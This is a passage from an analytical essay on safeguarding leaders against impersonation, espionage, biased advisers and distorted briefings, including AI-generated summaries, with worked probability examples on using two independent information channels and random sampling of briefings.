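Calling back takes a few minutes and can be awkward. A junior aide may not want to question a message from the White House chief of staff, and the people who impersonated Susie Wiles benefited from that. Leaders can make it easier by requiring the check for certain requests, such as introductions, payments and moves to another messaging app, so that calling back doesn't imply suspicion. The rule will sometimes cause a harmful delay in an emergency, so the office needs to decide in advance who can waive it.

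Better account security prevents some of the attacks that people would otherwise have to catch by calling to check. A physical security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps when signing in, will not work on an imitation of the real website. Google told Krebs on Security in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost control of a work account to phishing since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. A key on John Podesta's account would probably have made his stolen password useless.

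Security keys protect only the services that use them. The attackers persuaded the German politicians to give them access on Signal, so a key on the politicians' office email would not have helped. Stronger account security also would not have stopped the North Korean operators from obtaining reports from experts who thought they were helping a colleague.

People who advise a leader without being on the payroll also need protection. Hackers got into Trump's 2024 campaign through the email of a consultant who had no formal post there. An office could offer security keys and technical help to anyone who regularly sends the leader advice, including relatives and former staff. Some would refuse because they wouldn't want a government or party technician near their private accounts. The office can still ask them not to send sensitive papers to those accounts.

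### Vetting, registration and disclosure

Vetting can uncover debts, false credentials and undisclosed foreign contacts before somebody gets access to a leader's papers. It works less well against people with a clean record and strong convictions. Ana Montes took little money and passed a polygraph test in 1994, about nine years after she began spying for Cuba. Most people a screening method flags will be innocent, so to avoid repeating what happened to Sherry Chen, the office should ask them further questions and give them a chance to answer before anyone loses a job.

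Limiting access avoids some of this unfairness because it applies to everyone. Krah let his whole team read his email and documents. If each assistant had seen only the files for their own work, Jian Guo would have had less to copy, and nobody would have had to guess at his loyalties. But limiting access also slows the office down, and colleagues can't easily cover for each other.

Access rules protect documents, but they don't stop an aide from keeping information from the person they work for, as Sun allegedly did with the governor. An office could list the invitations and requests its staff turned down and have a second person read the list each week, which would also catch honest mistakes. This adds a little paperwork, but far less than having two people handle every request.

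Since 1938 the United States has required people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register, with some exemptions. An aide can look up a registered lobbyist and take the client's interests into account. Secret agents will not register, but prosecutors can then charge them for failing to, as they did with Sun.

A broad definition of "foreign agent" can deter charities and universities from ordinary contact with foreigners, and governments can use it against their critics. Russia has applied its 2012 foreign agent law to human rights groups and independent news organisations. A narrower definition burdens fewer innocent people but is easier for lobbyists to avoid.

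Disclosing who pays for an adviser's post helps in a similar way. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the minister can make good use of a biased adviser because the minister knows the bias. A Horizon fellow's payer is public, but the largest recent grants to Horizon came through funds that pass on other people's money. Useful disclosure would have to name the original donors and any interests they have in the policy. Some donors have honest reasons for staying anonymous and would give less if they were named.

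People may also make poor use of what they learn from disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A minister's staff have more experience than the volunteers and can remember who misled them last time. Still, the experiment is a reason to pair disclosure with a second opinion.

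### Sources and stated confidence

Provenance, a record of where a claim came from and who or what has altered it, lets a reader check a summary against its sources. The most useful form is a link from each claim to the exact passage behind it. In the antibiotics case, the minister could have used such a link to trace "exports will probably stop" to a contact who had heard it from a colleague.

Links to sources help only if someone opens them. In the EBU and BBC test, assistants often cited pages that did not support their claims, and a reader who trusted such a citation was worse off than one given no citation. Even an accurate link does not show that the source is right. The claims about mobile laboratories in Iraq could all have linked correctly to interviews with Curveball, whose account was false.

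American intelligence agencies have had rules on how analysts report their sources and judgments since 2007, adopted after the intelligence failures over Iraq. The directive on sourcing requires analysts to cite their sources and describe what makes them more or less reliable. A second directive, on analytic standards, requires them to explain their uncertainty and to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. It also gives probability words fixed meanings, so that "unlikely" means a 20% to 45% chance and "likely" means 55% to 80%.

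The attaché's one chance in three would have been "unlikely" on this scale. An analyst who followed the rules would have written that exports were unlikely to stop, and that this judgment rested on one second-hand source with a mixed record. The AI assistant's "probably" would then have contradicted the analyst's text, and an aide comparing the two would have seen the error immediately. In the invented ministry, an aide could not have caught the error this way, because the analyst had removed both the figure and the reason for doubt.

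Such rules take time to follow and make documents longer. They also cover the agencies' products but not the note an aide writes on the front of a folder. An office can extend them to such notes with little effort by requiring every summary to keep the probability and the weakest link in the evidence, even when it cuts everything else. But a busy reader may skip the caveats anyway, as the two-paragraph dissent in the 2002 Iraq estimate shows.

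Keeping records helps organisations find faults afterwards. David C suggests that they log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything a model receives and writes, as DBT did with its version of Redbox. But such a log would be an attractive target, because it would contain the minister's papers and the staff's questions about them.

### Two channels

A leader can also get the same information by a second route. Take the compromised channel from the start, in which a flagged warning had a 41% chance of being true. Suppose a second channel has the same weaknesses, including an outsider who controls it 5% of the time, but its errors are independent of the first one's. Each channel flags 90.5% of true warnings and 14.5% of false ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, 100 of them true, both channels flag:

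100 × 0.905² ≈ 81.9 true warnings and 900 × 0.145² ≈ 18.9 false ones

P(true | both flag) = 81.9 / (81.9 + 18.9) ≈ 81%

Two mediocre channels together are much better than either alone because they are rarely wrong about the same warning. But if both rely on the same AI tool and always agree, the second flag leaves the chance at 41%.

In one intermediate case, honest mistakes in the two channels are independent, but one outsider controls both channels at the same moments. About 82 true and 53.6 false warnings then get two flags.

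| Arrangement | Chance that a warning flagged by every channel is true |
|---|---|
| One channel | 41% |
| Two channels with independent errors | 81% |
| Two channels that the same outsider controls at the same times | 60% |
| Two channels that always agree | 41% |

A decision maker who acts only when both channels agree would miss about 18 of the 100 true warnings, compared with between nine and ten when relying on one channel. The channels would also disagree on about 240 of the 1,000 warnings, and only about 17 of those would be true. Somebody has to look into these disagreements or accept missing the true warnings among them.

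An office that fears suppressed warnings should respond to a flag from either of two independent channels. If an outsider silences a channel 5% of the time, an office with one channel misses 14.5 of the 100 true warnings, while an office that responds to either of two misses only about two. False alarms rise from about 86 to 163, which may be acceptable for a shortage of medicine but not for a routine trade dispute.

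A second report is easier to get than an independent one. A minister who telephones the attaché avoids mistakes made by the analyst, the aide and the assistant, but both accounts still come from the same contact at the chemical works. Another supplier or the shipping records would provide an independent check on the event. Two AI products may also share errors, as Kim and colleagues found. Evaluators with direct access, such as Transluce at OpenAI, can give boards that oversee AI companies information that has not passed through management.

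### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that presidents should hear advisers with different views debate the options. He listed ways that advice goes wrong, such as when a president depends on a single channel of information, or when advisers settle their differences privately before presenting a unanimous recommendation.

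George thought the advisers needed roughly comparable information, staff, status and bargaining skill. Otherwise, the strongest department would win even if its opponents were invited to the meeting. The president had to take part, and the debate needed enough time. George wanted a "custodian", normally the national security adviser, to look after the process by strengthening weak advocates, finding someone to argue for an unpopular option and opening new channels of information.

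I. M. Destler commented on the proposal's limits and drawbacks in the same issue of the American Political Science Review. There are good reasons to doubt the proposal. A debate takes up the time of busy people, so a leader can hold one for only a few decisions. A president who dislikes open argument will probably avoid it whatever the rules require. A national security adviser who is supposed to keep the debate fair usually has strong opinions about what the outcome should be.

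These are reasons to reserve multiple advocacy for large decisions, and perhaps to give the custodian's job to somebody without a stake in the result. Multiple advocacy also has a weakness that George had no reason to consider in 1972. If the advocates all prepare from the same AI summary, they may disagree fiercely about the stockpile without any of them questioning whether exports are likely to stop, so at least one of them should have to read the attaché's report.

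### Sampling the raw material

Someone in the leader's office can regularly pick a few briefings at random and compare them with the original documents. Koppers' schedulers did something similar when they telephoned the plants. The person checking should read the original first, because the radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion along with the image often adopted it.

If a tool or an aide distorts 5% of briefings, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

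1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If an outsider has altered only one briefing in 1,000, the same sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore help find a careless analyst or a tool that keeps dropping caveats, but it will probably miss a rare attack aimed at one decision. For the few decisions where a mistake would have very serious consequences, the office should always read the originals. Checking the 60 sampled briefings at ten minutes each takes ten hours, which is manageable for a ministry but a lot for a single member of parliament.

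The sample also has to include material that never reached a briefing. Checking the six reports the ministry's analyst kept would show whether she summarised them fairly, but any warning she wrongly rejected would be among the other 34.
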